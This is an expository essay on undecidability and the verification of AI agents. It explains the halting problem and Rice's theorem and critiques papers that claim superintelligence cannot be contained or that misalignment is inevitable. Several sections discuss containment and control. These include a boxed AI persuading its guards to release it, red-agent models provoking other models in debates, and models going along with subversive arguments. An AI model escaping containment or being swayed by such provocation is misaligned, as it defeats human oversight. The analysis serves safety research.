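# Undecidability and the verification of AI agents: what the theorems prove and which practical claims they touch

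## Programs, properties and verifiers: what Rice's theorem says

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. In 1936 Alan Turing precisely defined what an algorithm is and identified questions that no algorithm can answer. In 1953 the logician H. G. Rice proved that the same is true of almost every question about what a computer program does.

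Since 2021 several researchers have applied these results to artificial intelligence. They argue, roughly, that an AI agent is a program and its safety depends on what the program does, so no procedure can check every agent for safety. Turning this argument into a theorem requires defining its terms. An *agent* is a program that receives inputs and produces actions, either once or in an endless cycle. A *behavioural property* depends only on what a program does, not on how someone wrote its code. A *verifier* is a procedure that takes an agent's description and returns a verdict on whether the agent has a given property. A *bridge theorem* transfers an undecidability result from programs in general to a formally defined agent, property and verifier.

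### Programs as inputs

A program is a finite text, so it can be the input of another program. Compilers and virus scanners take programs as input. So does an interpreter, which takes a program p and an input x and does what p would do on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) develops the idea with Turing machines, in which a head moves along an unlimited tape and reads and writes symbols according to a finite list of rules. One such machine can simulate all the others. Python, C, Java and many other systems compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, so the choice of language makes no difference to the theorems.

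The Church–Turing thesis goes further and holds that Turing machines capture every mechanical procedure. Nobody can prove it, since "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that known physics supports it, and that therefore no machine, however intelligent, could compute anything a Turing machine cannot. If so, an impossibility proof about verifiers also applies to verifiers that are advanced AI systems.

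A program may run forever on some inputs, so it computes a *partial computable function*, which has a value exactly on those inputs where the program stops with an output. Infinitely many program texts compute the same function, because one can always add another line that has no effect.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that correctly decides, for every program p and every input x, whether p stops when it runs on x. No such algorithm exists, and the proof is short.

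Suppose that H is such an algorithm. For every pair (p, x) it stops, and it returns "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs forever. We can use H to write another program, D. Given a text p, D computes H(p, p), which is H's answer for p run on its own text. D then loops forever if the answer is "yes" and stops if it is "no".

Let d be the text of D, and run D on d. If D stops, then H(d, d) was "no", so by assumption D runs for ever on d. If D runs for ever, then H(d, d) was "yes", so D stops on d. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

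Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It can be laid out as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text, where each cell records whether the program stops on that text. D does the opposite of each program on that program's own text, so D differs from every row, even though every program has a row. For any proposed H, the argument also supplies the text of a particular program on which H returns a wrong answer or never returns one.

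Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, reach a mixed verdict. They note that Turing's paper does not contain the term, the modern formulation or the usual self-referential proof, and that he first proved the undecidability of the "circle-free problem", which asks whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever. That version is closer to agents that never stop. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, partly supports the view that the name and the first explicit statement come from a 1958 book by the logician Martin Davis.

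### Deciding, confirming and reducing

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer. Halting is undecidable. Running p on x will eventually show that it stops, if it does, but can't show that it never will.

A set of programs is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, though it may run for ever on non-members. Textbooks call such sets "computably enumerable" or "recognizable". The set of pairs (p, x) for which p stops on x is confirmable. The set of pairs for which p runs for ever is not, because of a general fact that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* credits to Emil Post (1944). If a set and its complement are both confirmable, we can decide the set by running the two procedures in alternation until one accepts.

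For some sets, no procedure can confirm membership and none can confirm non-membership. *Notes on Effective Computability* (Keller, 2006) proves this for the set of programs that stop on every input. Half of the proof shows that no procedure can confirm membership in this set. Given a program p and an input x, we can write a new program that takes a number n and runs p on x for n steps. If p stops within those steps, the new program loops for ever; otherwise it stops. The new program therefore stops on every n exactly when p never stops on x. So a procedure that could confirm that a program stops on every input could also confirm non-halting, which is impossible.

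That proof is an example of a *reduction*, a computable translation of one question into another that preserves the answer, so that an algorithm for the second question would solve the first. To show that a new question is hard, one translates a question already known to be hard into it. Keller also warns that a special case of an undecidable question can be easy. "Does p stop when its tape is blank?" is a special case of the halting problem, so proving it undecidable takes its own reduction, which writes the input x into the text of the program. AI agents are likewise a special case of programs, so a question that is undecidable for programs in general is not automatically undecidable for agents.

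### Rice's theorem and its proof

Let S be a set of partial computable functions. Rice's theorem states that the question "does this program compute a function in S?" is decidable only if S is empty or contains every partial computable function. These two cases are trivial because a verifier can answer "no" for every program in the first and "yes" for every program in the second.

For the proof, suppose that S is neither empty nor everything, and that some algorithm R decides membership. Consider the function that has no value anywhere, which a program computes if it loops on every input. Assume first that this function is outside S. Since S is not empty, there is some program q whose function is in S. Now take any p and x and write a program B that does two things on an input n:

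1. It runs p on x, ignoring n.
2. If that run ends, it runs q on n and returns the result.

We can write B mechanically by pasting texts together, without running anything. If p stops on x, then B computes the same function as q, so B's function is in S. If p never stops on x, B never gets past the first step, so its function has no value on any input and is outside S. We could therefore use R's verdict on B to decide whether p stops on x, which would solve the halting problem. If the function with no values is in S instead, the same argument works for the complement of S, with R's verdicts swapped.

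In one step, the proof infers that B has the property because q does, and this step requires the property to be behavioural. B is longer and slower than q, but it computes the same function. If the property depended on length or speed, B could lack it even though q has it, and we could learn nothing about p from the verdict on B.

This is why the theorem does not apply to "has fewer than 100 lines". A 40-line q has the property, but B contains the texts of p and x and may run to thousands of lines. The property is also decidable, by counting lines. The theorem does apply to "ever outputs 0", because that property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it. The reduction uses a program that runs p on x, then outputs 0. If a program ever outputs 0, this can still be confirmed by running it on the first k inputs for k steps each, for k = 1,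 2, 3 and so on, until a 0 appears.

"What a program does" here means only the relation between its input and output. Running time and memory use fall outside this definition, and Fox classes both with the properties of the text. Some properties outside the definition are still undecidable. One is "stops when given its own text", the property used in the diagonal argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly lists it among the properties fixed by a program's function. One can write a program that stops on its own text and on no other input, and then a second program, with a different text, that computes the same function. The second program does not stop on its own text, so the property is not behavioural and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

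Rice's theorem can be proved without constructing a program that refers to itself. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. No algorithm decides this for all such equations. The proof supposes that a decider exists for some property of programs and applies it to two programs that both search for a solution of the same equation. If they find one, the first program goes on to behave like a program with the property and the second like a program without it, so the decider gives different verdicts. If there is no solution, both search forever and compute the same function, so the verdicts must be the same. Comparing the verdicts would therefore decide whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do in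 general. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the argument. However, the proof takes the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem as an axiom, and the standard proof of that result relies on a diagonal argument, so self-reference still enters indirectly.

### The four choices in a bridge theorem

To extend undecidability results to AI, one has to specify the class of agents, the property, the kind of verifier, and the map that turns a program and its input into an agent. A toy agent is enough to show the role of each.

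*The class of agents.* A mail agent reads one message and returns one action, both coded as numbers. Action 0 deletes the mail archive. Every other number is a harmless reply. Any program counts as a mail agent, including one that runs forever on some messages and so takes no action on them.

The property is that the agent never deletes the archive, whatever the message. It is behavioural, and it is non-trivial because the agent that always returns 1 has it and the agent that always returns 0 does not.

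*The verifier.* It reads the agent's text, always stops, and is always right.

*The map.* From p and x, write the agent that ignores its message, runs p on x, and returns 0 if the run ends. This agent is safe exactly when p never stops on x. The verifier would therefore solve the halting problem, so it does not exist. (The 2021 argument about containing a superintelligence uses the same map, with harm to humans in the place of the deleted archive.)

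The first part of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses the broadest possible definitions. The agents are all Turing machines, an "alignment property" is any set of partial computable functions, and a "universal alignment verifier" decides, for any machine, whether the function it computes belongs to that set. The bridge theorem is then Rice's theorem restated in these terms, so it needs no further proof. The remaining task is to show that the definitions fit the AI systems of interest.

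Restricting the class of agents or changing the property can make the question decidable. Suppose each mail agent is a look-up table that lists a reply to each of the first thousand messages and replies 1 to all others. We can then decide whether an agent is safe by reading its table. The reduction doesn't prove undecidability for this class, because the agents it produces are not tables. If the property is instead "the text contains no instruction that can delete the archive", searching the program's text may be enough to decide it, depending on the language.

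Restricting the class of agents does not always make safety decidable, because a different map may work for the narrower class. One might object that the agents in the map above are unrealistic, since they ignore their messages and may run forever, and consider only agents that answer every message in finite time. This class still includes an agent that, on message number m, runs p on x for m steps, returns 0 if p has stopped by then, and otherwise sends a harmless reply. The agent always answers, and it is safe exactly when p never stops on x. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a version of the theorem for functions that have a value everywhere. It covers questions about the set of values a function takes, such as whether the set contains 0. The restriction does make some other questions decidable. For example, one can determine whether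 the agent deletes the archive on message 5 by running it on that message until it answers.

The choice of verifier probably matters most in practice. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies an agent that lacks the property, and *complete* if it certifies every agent that has it. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to stop. Giving up completeness is enough to make verification possible. For example, a verifier could certify a mail agent if every return instruction in the agent's text names a fixed number other than 0, and abstain otherwise. This verifier is sound and always stops, but it abstains on the safe agent that returns m + 1 on message m.

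A verifier might instead check a *certificate*, finite evidence for a verdict that a procedure can check, with a check that always stops after finite time. The person who built the agent might supply a mathematical proof, for instance. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that certificates of this kind can cover exactly the confirmable sets. If every member of a set has a certificate and no non-member does, one can confirm membership by trying all possible certificates in turn. In the other direction, if some procedure confirms the members, then the number of steps it needs is itself a certificate. For the full class of mail agents, the possibilities are these:

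| Kind of verifier | "Never deletes the archive" | "Deletes the archive on some message" |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops, sound and complete | Impossible | Impossible |
| Sound and complete, but may run for ever on agents without the property | Impossible | Possible: try more messages for more steps |
| Always stops, sound, may abstain | Possible, but misses some safe agents | Possible, but misses some unsafe agents |
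| Checks a supplied certificate; sound, with a certificate for every agent that has the property | Impossible | Possible: the certificate is a message and a number of steps |

### One agent or every agent

The result for mail agents is that for every verifier there is an agent on which it fails. The agent depends on the verifier, and another verifier may handle the same agent easily. The theorem doesn't establish the claim with the quantifiers in the opposite order, that there is a single agent on which every verifier fails.

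For one agent and one yes-or-no question, the stronger claim is always false. For example, a particular mail agent either deletes the archive at some point or never does. One of the two programs "always print yes" and "always print no" is therefore a correct algorithm for deciding whether it does, and it halts immediately. This is useless for verification because we may not know which program is correct. But it shows that the difficulty with a single agent is a lack of knowledge rather than undecidability.

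A single program can still be very hard to verify. Pérez-Acle describes a short, readable program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action (opening a safe) if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program never does so exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. A proof of the conjecture would therefore verify the program. Rice allowed for such cases in 1953, immediately after stating that no general method exists: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Whether a given formal system contains the necessary proof is a separate question, which falls under Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

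As with a single agent, a finite table of correct answers decides the question for any finite collection of agents. A verifier that always answers must therefore be wrong about infinitely many mail agents. If it erred on only finitely many, a table of corrections would turn it into the decider that cannot exist. The theorem does not determine how many of those agents anybody would ever build.

A problem about a single agent can still be undecidable if the question varies. For example, a mail agent might read each message as a program together with an input, run it, and delete the archive if the run ends. Deciding for every message m whether this agent will delete the archive is the halting problem. If both the agent and the question are fixed, the problem is decidable, because a program that always outputs the one correct answer solves it. Gumbau Mezquita states, as a corollary of Rice's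 theorem, that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property "of a Turing-complete AGI" is undecidable. If this is a claim about one system and one property, it goes further than Rice's theorem, which concerns the collection of all programs. The paper does allow elsewhere that one can verify a fixed finite system at a given moment.

Mistakes in the order of quantifiers can also occur inside a proof. To show that a property of the text can be undecidable, Fox takes, for each number n, the set of Turing machines that have n states and halt on every input. The proof assumes that each of these sets has a decider, then uses a single decider that takes n as an input, which does not follow. If the tape alphabet is fixed, there are only finitely many machines with n states, up to renaming the states, so each set can be decided by a table, but no algorithm produces the right table for every n. Fox's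 definition leaves the alphabet open, and with unlimited symbols the conclusion does hold for all but the smallest n, but it needs a different argument.

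## Two claims that a safe superintelligence is mathematically impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents what is probably the most publicised bridge theorem. It argues that no algorithm can reliably keep a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human, from harming people. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that sufficiently advanced AI will inevitably be misaligned, meaning that its behaviour will depart from human values. Both papers reduce the halting problem to a question about AI agents. The reductions work, but it is much less clear that the conclusions follow from them.

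### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R. It receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output R(D). They divide the task of containing it between two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and "false" otherwise.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm. It blocks the run if the answer is "true" and allows it if the answer is "false".

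Control requires Harm, so the question is whether Harm can exist. The agents here are all programs, each run once on one input. The property concerns a program and its input, and the verifier must always halt with the right answer.

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a pair (T, I), where T is a Turing machine and I is an input for T. HaltHarm does two things:

1. It runs T on I.
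2. It executes HarmHumans(), an explicit routine that harms humans and takes a finite time.

T has no contact with the outside world, so the first step is harmless. HaltHarm therefore harms humans on the input (T, I) exactly when T stops on I. If Harm existed, then for every T and I we could compute Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) and learn whether T stops on I. This would solve the halting problem, so Harm doesn't exist.

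The proof is correct, but it does not depend on what HarmHumans() does. If HarmHumans() were replaced with a routine that cures malaria, the same argument would show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will cure malaria. The theorem is therefore not evidence that programs, or intelligent programs, tend towards harm.

The paper extends its argument from programs to superintelligence by adding Assumption 2, which has two parts. The program R can do whatever a universal Turing machine can, and D covers every input such a machine could receive, since the paper sets no limit on the complexity of either. The language of R must also contain at least one explicit operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans in finite time. Corollary 3 then states that the containment problem is incomputable, which Alfonseca and colleagues explain as meaning that no single algorithm solves every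 instance of the problem.

They make two further claims that the proof does not support. The first is that any solution to the harming problem would have to simulate R(D). But if a program can do harm only by calling HarmHumans(), a verifier can certify any program whose text contains no such call without running it.

The other claim is that we might not recognise a superintelligence when it arrives, because Rice's theorem makes every non-trivial property of a Turing machine undecidable. This omits the theorem's condition that the property must be behavioural. Fox raises this objection and concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent or contained is not necessarily impossible. The objection holds against the claim about recognising superintelligence, since intelligence might depend on how quickly a program finds its answers, which Rice's theorem does not cover. The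 objection does not affect the theorem about harm, which is proved by a separate reduction without Rice's theorem.

### What the public heard

Two of the authors worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The Max Planck Society wrote in its press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI".

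The paper includes several qualifications that are all missing from the press text. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with other incomputable problems of practical importance, such as checking source code, where researchers have made progress with approximate solutions. In the best case, they write, we would have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. They point out that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee and are, for practical purposes, confident that these won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they say that computability theory can't answer this.

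Even the remark about error rates is too pessimistic, because a verifier that may abstain can avoid certifying any harmful run. Its only errors are then harmless runs that it declines to certify.

The containment algorithm described in the press text is a case of this. It first simulates the AI and stops it if the simulation turns out harmful. Co-author Iyad Rahwan objects that such an algorithm could inadvertently halt its own operations, and that nobody would then know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI. But the AI does not act in either case, because the algorithm simulates it first. If the simulator recognises harm when it occurs, the scheme never releases a harmful run, and the only harmless runs it fails to release are those that never end. This doesn't matter if the agent acts only through its final output, as in the paper's definition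 of a superintelligent machine, because an endless run has no final output. It would be a serious defect for an agent that is supposed to keep working indefinitely.

### Particular programs and arbitrary inputs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge answered the paper within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but disputes its relevance. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable, and researchers have formally verified software as complex as an operating system.

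People can settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, though even tiny programs may take them decades. The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues gives the example of busy beavers. Among Turing machines with a given number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols. No algorithm recognises busy beavers in general. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote the paper, experts believed that about 40 machines with only five states ran for ever, but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

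However, CSER's reply is incomplete because it changes a detail of the reduction. The reply restates the argument using a program with the text of a second program built into it, so every instance of the halting problem yields a different program to check. In the original, HaltHarm is one fixed program that receives T as part of its input. An engineer can fully understand HaltHarm's two steps, but no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will do harm. The same is true of the mail agent that runs each message as a program, and of an AI agent that runs code sent by its users if the outcome of that code can trigger a harmful action.

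The engineer has a good answer to this, though. Before releasing HaltHarm, the engineer needs to know whether it is harmless on all inputs. It isn't, since T might be a machine that halts at once. The engineer would therefore reject HaltHarm and build something else that is provably harmless on all inputs. Undecidability only rules out deploying HaltHarm anyway and sorting its inputs perfectly in advance. Even then, an imperfect filter could admit only inputs in which T has no rule that leads to a halting state, which are safe because HaltHarm never gets past its first step on them.

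CSER also argues that designers could build an AI so that it does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems that people want solved are not arbitrary, and a capable system would mostly choose routines that are likely to finish and help. This addresses Assumption 2 directly, but it may make the agent much less capable, because running programs it has written is a very general tool. Designers may not need this restriction, since the agent can run any program as long as the result cannot trigger a harmful operation.

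CSER says that complex programs can have unintended consequences, and calls this "a great potential source of risk". It doesn't claim that advanced AI would be safe or easy to predict.

### Universal computation without harm

An interpreter can be built to run any program on any input and write the result to a tape that nothing else reads. It is universal, but it is harmless on every input because none of its operations affect anything outside it. Many questions about it are undecidable, for example whether it will ever write a 0 on a given input. But we can verify that it never executes HarmHumans() by checking its list of operations.

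The proof of the harming theorem depends on such a machine. HaltHarm first runs an arbitrary Turing machine T, and the argument requires this step to be harmless whatever T is. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore rely on the assumption that universal computation can run safely in isolation. Harm is undecidable because the second part of Assumption 2 provides an explicit harming operation, and HaltHarm is constructed so that the outcome of an arbitrary computation determines whether that operation runs.

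Without that connection, the two parts of the assumption are not enough, even together. A program might contain a universal interpreter in one component and a dangerous operation in another, and execute the operation only when a human turns a key. If nothing the interpreter does can turn the key or get around it, the interpreter's unpredictability doesn't affect whether the operation runs.

A defender of the paper could reply that this separation is unrealistic, because a superintelligence that affects nothing is useless, and one that affects anything may find a harmful way to do it. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this problem before the mathematics. They say that completely isolating the machine would mean forgoing its benefits, while a machine that only answers questions might persuade its guards to release it. They cite an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as evidence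 that such persuasion is possible. They also mention a proposal to restrict the machine to yes-or-no answers.

I this way the worry about containment rests on how many channels a capable agent could exploit.

That is a serious reason for concern, but it does not come from computability theory. It would apply equally to a machine with a small, fixed memory, and every question about such a machine's behaviour is decidable.

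The paper also assumes without proof that a superintelligence must be universal. In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) tries to derive universality from autonomy. Azadi defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states not fully determined by its immediate input, generates some of its actions from its own logic, and can read from and write to its environment. The theorem states that such an agent must be Turing-complete if it can achieve arbitrary goals. For the proof, Azadi gives the agent the goal of simulating a universal machine, with the environment as its tape, and then chooses the agent's rules so that it succeeds. This shows that some autonomous agents are universal, but not that all are, unless "arbitrary goals" already includes universal simulation, in which case the theorem assumes its conclusion.

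Universality is a weak basis for predicting harm. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that we would hardly call people "unpredictable in principle" for that reason, because they have reasons for the procedures they choose to carry out.

### From undecidable to misaligned

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assume that any AI with general intelligence must be computationally universal and must work within a formal system expressive enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. The theorem shows that such a system, if consistent, cannot prove some true statements. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues' *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* gives two arguments as proof of the impossibility claim.

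According to the argument from Gödel, an AI will meet true statements that its formal system cannot prove. It must then fall back on heuristics or outside data, which leads to unpredictable outcomes. On this argument, any system of constraints we add is also incomplete, so no finite hierarchy of control makes the AI fully predictable.

But incompleteness limits what a formal system can prove, and an agent can act without proving everything. An agent might search for a proof for one minute and do nothing if it finds none. Although its formal system is incomplete, we can predict that it will do nothing when a statement is unprovable.

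The argument from Turing is a reduction from the halting problem. The supplement models a language-model agent as a process that keeps updating itself and produces an output for each input. The agent *converges* if its outputs for every input settle into a stable function, and *diverges* if they don't settle for some input. Given a Turing machine M and an input x, the proof constructs an agent that simulates M on x and whose outputs become constant if M stops but oscillate forever if it doesn't. The agent therefore converges exactly when M stops on x, so no algorithm can decide convergence for all such agents.

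This is a valid theorem about self-updating programs in general. The paper extends it to "any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent built on a large language model, but the construction does not show that a language model can act as the constructed agent. Deciding convergence is also harder in general than the halting problem, not equivalent to it as the paper claims. The reduction shows only that it is at least as hard, but even a device that solved the halting problem could not always tell whether a sequence of outputs will eventually stop changing.

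More importantly, we can't tell whether an agent is aligned from whether its outputs converge. A mail agent that deletes the archive whenever a message arrives converges immediately, while one that alternates for ever between two harmless replies never converges.

A similar theorem about alignment itself would not repair this argument. If no algorithm can decide which advanced agents are aligned, then misalignment is not inevitable. If every advanced agent were misaligned, a verifier that always answered "misaligned" would always be right, and the question would be decidable. If there were finitely many exceptions, the verifier could keep a list of them. Alignment can be undecidable for a class of agents only if the class contains infinitely many aligned agents and infinitely many misaligned ones.

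Undecidability could imply a weaker claim, that no general method can establish for every agent whether it is aligned. The opening summary of King's College London's press text, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), calls perfect alignment "mathematically impossible", while a later passage calls "perfect guaranteed alignment" impossible. The word "guaranteed" weakens the claim considerably, but even the later version is too strong if it means that nobody could ever build one agent together with a proof that it is aligned.

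### Competing agents as a remedy

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose accepting misalignment and maintaining many AI agents with different, partly overlapping goals, which they call "agentic neurodivergence". The agents would compete and cooperate, so that no single agent could dominate and the others could counteract any that became harmful.

The undecidability argument gives no reason to prefer this arrangement. One program can simulate a group of interacting programs, so a proof that covers all programs also covers the group. The authors reject a central coordinator because it would be another uncontrollable agent, but they do not apply this reasoning to the ecosystem as a whole. They also draw opposite conclusions from the theorem. The supplement concludes that steering an AI is impossible, while the paper says the same uncomputability allows humans or allied AIs to counteract harmful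 actions.

The supplement also argues that if n agents have distinct, "orthogonal" objectives, the probability that all of them adopt harmful behaviour falls exponentially with n. This holds if the agents fail independently, which is doubtful, and the supplement itself suggests that similarities between the models may come from shared biases in their training data. If ten agents do fail independently, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one fails is about 65 per cent, and it rises as we add agents. Which number matters depends on whether the remaining agents can stop any that fail.

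The experiment consisted of ten debates on ethical questions, such as euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of natural resources, in two configurations. In one, a human expert in AI ethics tried to provoke a group of models that the paper classes as proprietary, including ChatGPT, Grok-2, Gemini and LLaMA. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, acted as provocateurs ("red agents") among other open models. The agents spoke in turn, and the red agents intervened 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the way through. A debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row, or 45 minutes.

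The authors analysed 1,029 comments. Their main measure, the opinion stability index, combines changes in a comment's meaning (with a weight of 0.4), in its complexity (0.3) and in its emotional tone (0.3). A drop below a threshold set for each topic counted as a change of opinion. These are the main results:

| | Proprietary group | Open group |
|---|---|---|
| Source of provocation | One human | Two models |
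| Clusters of distinct meanings | At most 5 | More than 12 |
| Changes of opinion | Sparse | Frequent |
| Most easily influenced model | LLaMA | openchat |

The open group produced more varied opinions, but the experiment can't show why. The groups differed in their models, the number of provocateurs and whether the provocateurs were human. According to the supplement, the second red agent probably contributed to the difference in opinions. The labels are also questionable, since Meta lets people download LLaMA's weights. The authors checked their automated measures themselves, on a subset of the debates. The models named in the results date from 2024 or earlier, so the findings may not apply to models from late 2026.

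The experiment also did not measure whether a group of agents prevented any harm, which is what the proposal needs to show. The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) interprets diversity of opinion as resilience, but its measures cover only tone, meaning and influence. It reports that two of the open models, qwen and dolphin-phi, frequently went along with the red agents' subversive arguments. This suggests that the openness to influence that makes an agent easy to correct also makes it easy to corrupt. A better test would start with a misaligned agent that can do damage in a simulated environment, and measure how often the others stop it.

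The experiment does not test the theorem either. The supplement's protocol ends a debate when the comments become similar enough to count as converged. The program can check this because it uses only comments the agents have already made, whereas the theorem is about what an agent will do over an unlimited future.

### Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers

Before either paper appeared, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued more broadly in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) that nobody can verify anything with complete certainty, including mathematical proofs, software and AI. In the paper, a verifier is anything that checks a proof, such as a person, a program or the whole mathematical community.

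Yampolskiy argues that we can trust a proof only as much as we trust whatever checked it. The checker may be faulty, so something else must check it, and so on. More checking raises the probability that the proof is correct but never to 100 per cent, and the chain usually ends with a human whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy cites estimates that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and that software has between 2.3 and 50 bugs per thousand lines of code. He concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

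The regress is a convincing argument against absolute certainty, and it doesn't need undecidability. Checking a formal proof is a decidable task, but the program that does it may have a bug, or the chip it runs on may fail. For the same reason, the argument isn't specific to AI. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified and is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". Yet the regress applies to that program's verifier too. If we can still call the program safe, then the regress alone can't be what makes advanced AI unsafe.

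The argument is much stronger when the stakes are this high. Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and argues that partial safety is not enough when a failure could end humanity. Small error rates also add up. If each certificate has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 certificates is wrong is almost 10 per cent. But how small the error can become, and how small it needs to be, are quantitative questions. The 2016 paper itself suggests that probabilistic verification could provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

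Even if every verifier worked flawlessly, no verifier that always stops could be both sound and complete for all programs. This limit, which follows from the undecidability theorems, is a different problem from the regress and has a different remedy. Several independent checkers make an undetected bug less likely, and restricting which systems one builds can make the question decidable, but neither remedy solves the other problem. Gumbau Mezquita treats the limit and the regress as a single obstruction. On that view, having one advanced AI supervise another leaves the problem unsolved, because certifying the supervisor raises the same undecidable question.

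Yampolskiy also argues that the burden of proof lies with those who think AI can be controlled, since nobody has shown that the control problem is solvable. He defines that problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". One controllable superintelligence would be enough to show that control is possible, so the undecidability of yes-or-no questions about every program does not make the problem unsolvable. Yampolskiy quotes a similar objection from Yudkowsky, that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible makes a claim about every possible mind design.

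The theorems are more relevant to the "global" version of the control problem, one of several definitions Yampolskiy collects, which requires that no advanced AI anywhere escape human control. A regulator with this task would have to judge systems that other people had built, possibly without verification in mind, and no procedure could judge all of them correctly. The regulator could still refuse every system that comes without a checkable proof of safety, though it would then refuse some safe ones too.

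## Agents that act without end: certifying them in advance or checking each action

Robots and software assistants receive an input, act, receive another input that may depend on what they just did, and continue with no planned end. A mail agent, by contrast, answers one message, and the superintelligent machine of Alfonseca and colleagues computes one output from one state of the world. Rice's theorem does not directly cover agents that keep acting, so undecidability results about them need their own proofs. Because these agents act step by step, we can check each action just before it takes effect instead of certifying the agent in advance, and this often works where certification is impossible.

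### Why Rice's theorem does not transfer directly

Rice's theorem concerns programs that turn an input into an output, including programs that run forever without answering. By contrast, robot programs interact with their surroundings and always produce an action in finite time, according to *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021).

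We can describe an interacting agent by its *policy*, the function that takes the history of inputs and actions so far and returns the next action. A history is a finite text, so a policy is an ordinary function from texts to actions.

The reduction behind Rice's theorem proves nothing about agents that must always respond in finite time. It produces programs that may never get past their first step. A robot running such a program might stand still forever in its first cycle, and it would then fall outside the class of agents that always act.

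### Jilk's theorem

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, set out a general formalism for endless agents. It adapts a model by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter in which agent and environment take turns. In cycle k the agent produces an action from a set Y, and the environment then returns a percept (an input) from a set X. Jilk's definitions are these:

- A history is a pair (x, y), where x is a string of percepts and y is a string of actions of the same length. H is the set of all histories.
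- A rule of conduct, or "deontology", is a set G of good histories. It is trivial if it is empty or contains all of H.
- G is viable if the empty history is good and if, for every good history (x, y) and every percept x′, there is an action y′ such that (xx′, yy′) is also good.
- A policy P has the property V if, for every good history (x, y) and every percept x′, the history (xx′, yP(x, y)) is good.

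An agent with property V never turns a good history into a bad one. It starts from the empty history, which is good, so its conduct stays good forever. V is slightly stricter than good conduct because it also covers good histories that the agent's own choices would never produce.

The theorem states that if G is non-trivial and viable, no algorithm decides for every policy whether it has V. Jilk's proof goes as follows:

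1. A policy is a computable partial function on H, whether or not it gives an action for every history.
2. Some policy has V. Because G is viable, a policy can choose a good action after every good history.
3. Some policy lacks V. Because G is non-trivial, there is a bad history. Remove its cycles one at a time from the end until the remainder is good, which happens at the empty history at the latest. A policy that now repeats the action from the last removed cycle lacks V.
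4. V is therefore a non-trivial property of partial functions, and by Rice's theorem it is undecidable.

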